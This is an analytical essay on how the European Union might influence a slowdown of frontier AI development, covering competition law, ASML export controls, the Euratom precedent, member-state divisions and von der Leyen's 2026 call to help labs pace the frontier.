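Companies sometimes comply with European rules and sometimes withhold their products instead. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI changed its privacy information and age checks and restored the service within about four weeks. A year later, Meta released image-reading versions of its Llama models under a licence that excluded users based in the EU. Withdrawing a model becomes more expensive for the developer as European sales grow, but it also hurts European customers, who will complain to their own governments first.

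Europe was first to pass a broad AI law, and this has had some effect. South Korea has since adopted its own general AI law, and Constantin notes that Amodei did not mention that much of what he was asking for had become law in Europe in August 2025. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen claims a wider influence, or at least a parallel development. In *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, Stan (2026) reports that she argued in September that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws.

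California's lawsuit against OpenAI two months later fits her argument. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and American states may have copied one another or reacted to the same incidents rather than followed the EU. The EU also postponed part of the AI Act this year, which makes it a less convincing example for others.

ASML's chip-making machines are more useful for cooperation than as a threat. The company sells its most advanced machines to only a handful of chipmakers, so it knows which factories can produce the processors for frontier models. A treaty limiting computing power would need that information to count the chips. Withholding the machines would affect the United States too slowly to be an effective threat, and the Dutch government, rather than the EU, issues the export licences. The United States has also led on export controls so far. For example, the Netherlands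 stopped exports of the most advanced machines to China in 2019 after pressure from Washington.

The EU has experience with joint rules. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, Commission inspectors check civil nuclear material in all member states, including France, which has nuclear weapons and keeps its military material outside the system. This shows governments can accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites if the rules clearly define what is off limits. But EU countries also share a court, a budget and a market that they would hate to lose. The United States and China share none of these, so the EU can offer them drafting skills and examples but not the conditions that made its own system work.

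Competition law may give the Commission more influence over the pace of AI development than any of its four usual sources of influence. Rival companies that agree to hold back their models look a lot like a cartel. The EU treaties forbid agreements between companies that limit or control technical development, and the Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide sales. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. A waiver from the US government would not protect AI companies from a similar case in Europe.

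Constantin is nearly right that "Europe has nobody to ask" for such a waiver. The Commission stopped granting exemptions in advance in 2004, and companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. But the Commission can still give guidance, as it did in April 2020 for drug makers that wanted to coordinate supplies to hospitals during the pandemic. It could also explain which agreements on AI safety it would accept, such as a common test before release, and which it would not, such as a secret deal on prices or launch dates. This guidance would not require a new law or consensus among 27 leaders.

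### Why others might not listen

Euronews published the sceptically titled *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) the day after von der Leyen promised to help slow the technology down. One reason for doubt is that Mistral is Europe's only developer anywhere near the frontier, so an EU promise to delay European models would do Europe little harm but also have little effect elsewhere.

Other governments may also suspect Europe of wanting the leading AI developers to pause so that it can catch up. If they stopped for 90 days, a European developer that was six months behind and kept working at its usual speed would end up only three months behind. American companies and the US government will notice this. The EU could address the suspicion by accepting the same limits for its own developers once they reach the same level, though Mistral would be unlikely to welcome that.

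Europe's small AI industry is an advantage in one respect, because a government with no leading AI company to protect can be a more credible host for inspectors or a register of incidents than the United States or China. Austria, similarly, hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency and does not build nuclear weapons. The EU weakens its case for hosting when it presents itself as a contender for AI leadership.

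American resistance is the more serious obstacle. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Rubio's cable to diplomats in July 2026 is consistent with that position. Without the United States, a treaty on frontier models would not cover most of the companies that build them. A limit on development would be pointless if it left out American laboratories, but the treaty could still set up common tests and an incident register for willing countries. American companies might join voluntarily, since several have asked for outside evaluation.

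The administration is only one part of the United States, and its policy can change. In June it used export controls to restrict a model that it considered dangerous, so it objects to control of AI by others rather than to government control as such. This makes a deal among governments, in which each enforces the rules at home, more plausible than a world agency with its own powers.

The 27 member states are also divided. During the negotiations on the AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for developers of general-purpose models with codes of conduct. They gave way, and the Act now includes the duties, but the three governments had shown how quickly they would defend a domestic industry. A treaty would reopen the argument and also raise the question of whether Chinese or American inspectors would be allowed into European data centres.

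These divisions matter because of how the EU approves international agreements. The Commission normally recommends talks, and the Council of the EU authorises them by giving a "negotiating mandate". Ministers gave one for the Council of Europe's convention in November 2022. The Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024, and the EU signed it that September, 22 months after the mandate. The Council of the EU usually needs only a qualified majority, but all 27 member states generally have to agree if an agreement extends into foreign and security policy. A treaty that restricted the most capable models could easily do so.

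### Who in Europe has backed a slowdown

The clearest support came from von der Leyen, in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, four days after Amodei's call. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she said the EU would convene AI laboratories to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the frontier. The word "help" suggests that the companies would set the pace and governments would make it easier for them to keep to it. The meeting could be worthwhile if the Commission used it to clarify the competition rules.

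The Commission also reminded companies of its existing powers. That September, the EU held that AI companies must prove they comply with safety rules to operate in Europe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. This sounds close to what Hinton wants, although the AI Act still relies on developers' own assessments.

Von der Leyen's support for pacing is hard to reconcile with her other plans. Two months after the address, she told the leaders that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, and one account of the plan includes European frontier models. She could argue that most of the money is for computing centres, which can run ordinary models safely, and that Europe needs its own experts to assess the dangerous ones. But a government that funds faster AI development while asking developers to slow down should say which goal takes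 priority when the two conflict.

European leaders have shown more support for overseeing AI than for slowing its development. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, endorsed the UN declaration on greater oversight of advanced models. In Dublin, Emmanuel Macron asked for faster decisions and more investment, which conflicts with a slowdown, although he was talking about European companies rather than the frontier as a whole. Costa favours regulation and international cooperation but has not used the word "pacing" in the remarks that reporters have quoted. None of these positions amounts to support for a treaty limiting AI's capabilities, though the open rejection of global control has come from the US government.

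Business managers in Europe have been bolder than most politicians. Forsdick (2026), in *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'*, reports that Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, was among technology leaders in Europe calling for global cooperation on regulating AI. Fortune's headline also mentions Microsoft. Both companies are American, so this is evidence that the debate had reached Europe, but not much evidence of what European developers want. Arthur Mensch, who runs the most important European developer, warned Europe a month later not to give up on frontier AI.

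### What the leaders said in Dublin, and since

Burne lists global governance among the subjects the leaders debated. Afterwards Costa stressed the importance of supervision and international cooperation, according to Xinhua. In the remarks Xinhua reported, he did not say which of the year's proposals the EU preferred. Hinton attended a month after signing the letter on containment, so the leaders could have asked him how such a body would work.

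The debate led to neither a negotiating mandate nor a common position on AI governance. An informal meeting could not have issued a mandate, but the leaders could have asked the Commission to prepare a recommendation. Their next formal meeting gave them little opportunity to do so, because Costa invited them to discuss the long-term budget and Ukraine's financing needs for 2027 (Costa, 2026, *Special European Council of 26-27 November 2026*).

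In his speech in Brussels in early December, Costa called for a "human-centred approach" to AI that combines innovation with fundamental rights, regulation and international cooperation, according to The Brussels Times. Hardly any of the 27 governments would object to that, so it gives negotiators little guidance. He also said that the European Council should resolve the most difficult political differences instead of trying to decide everything. In AI governance, those would include whether to join a testing body under American leadership, whether to work with China on containment, and whether to let outsiders inspect European data centres.

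The UN's next Global Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. If the leaders have not settled any of these questions by then, Commission officials will probably have to repeat what they said in Geneva.
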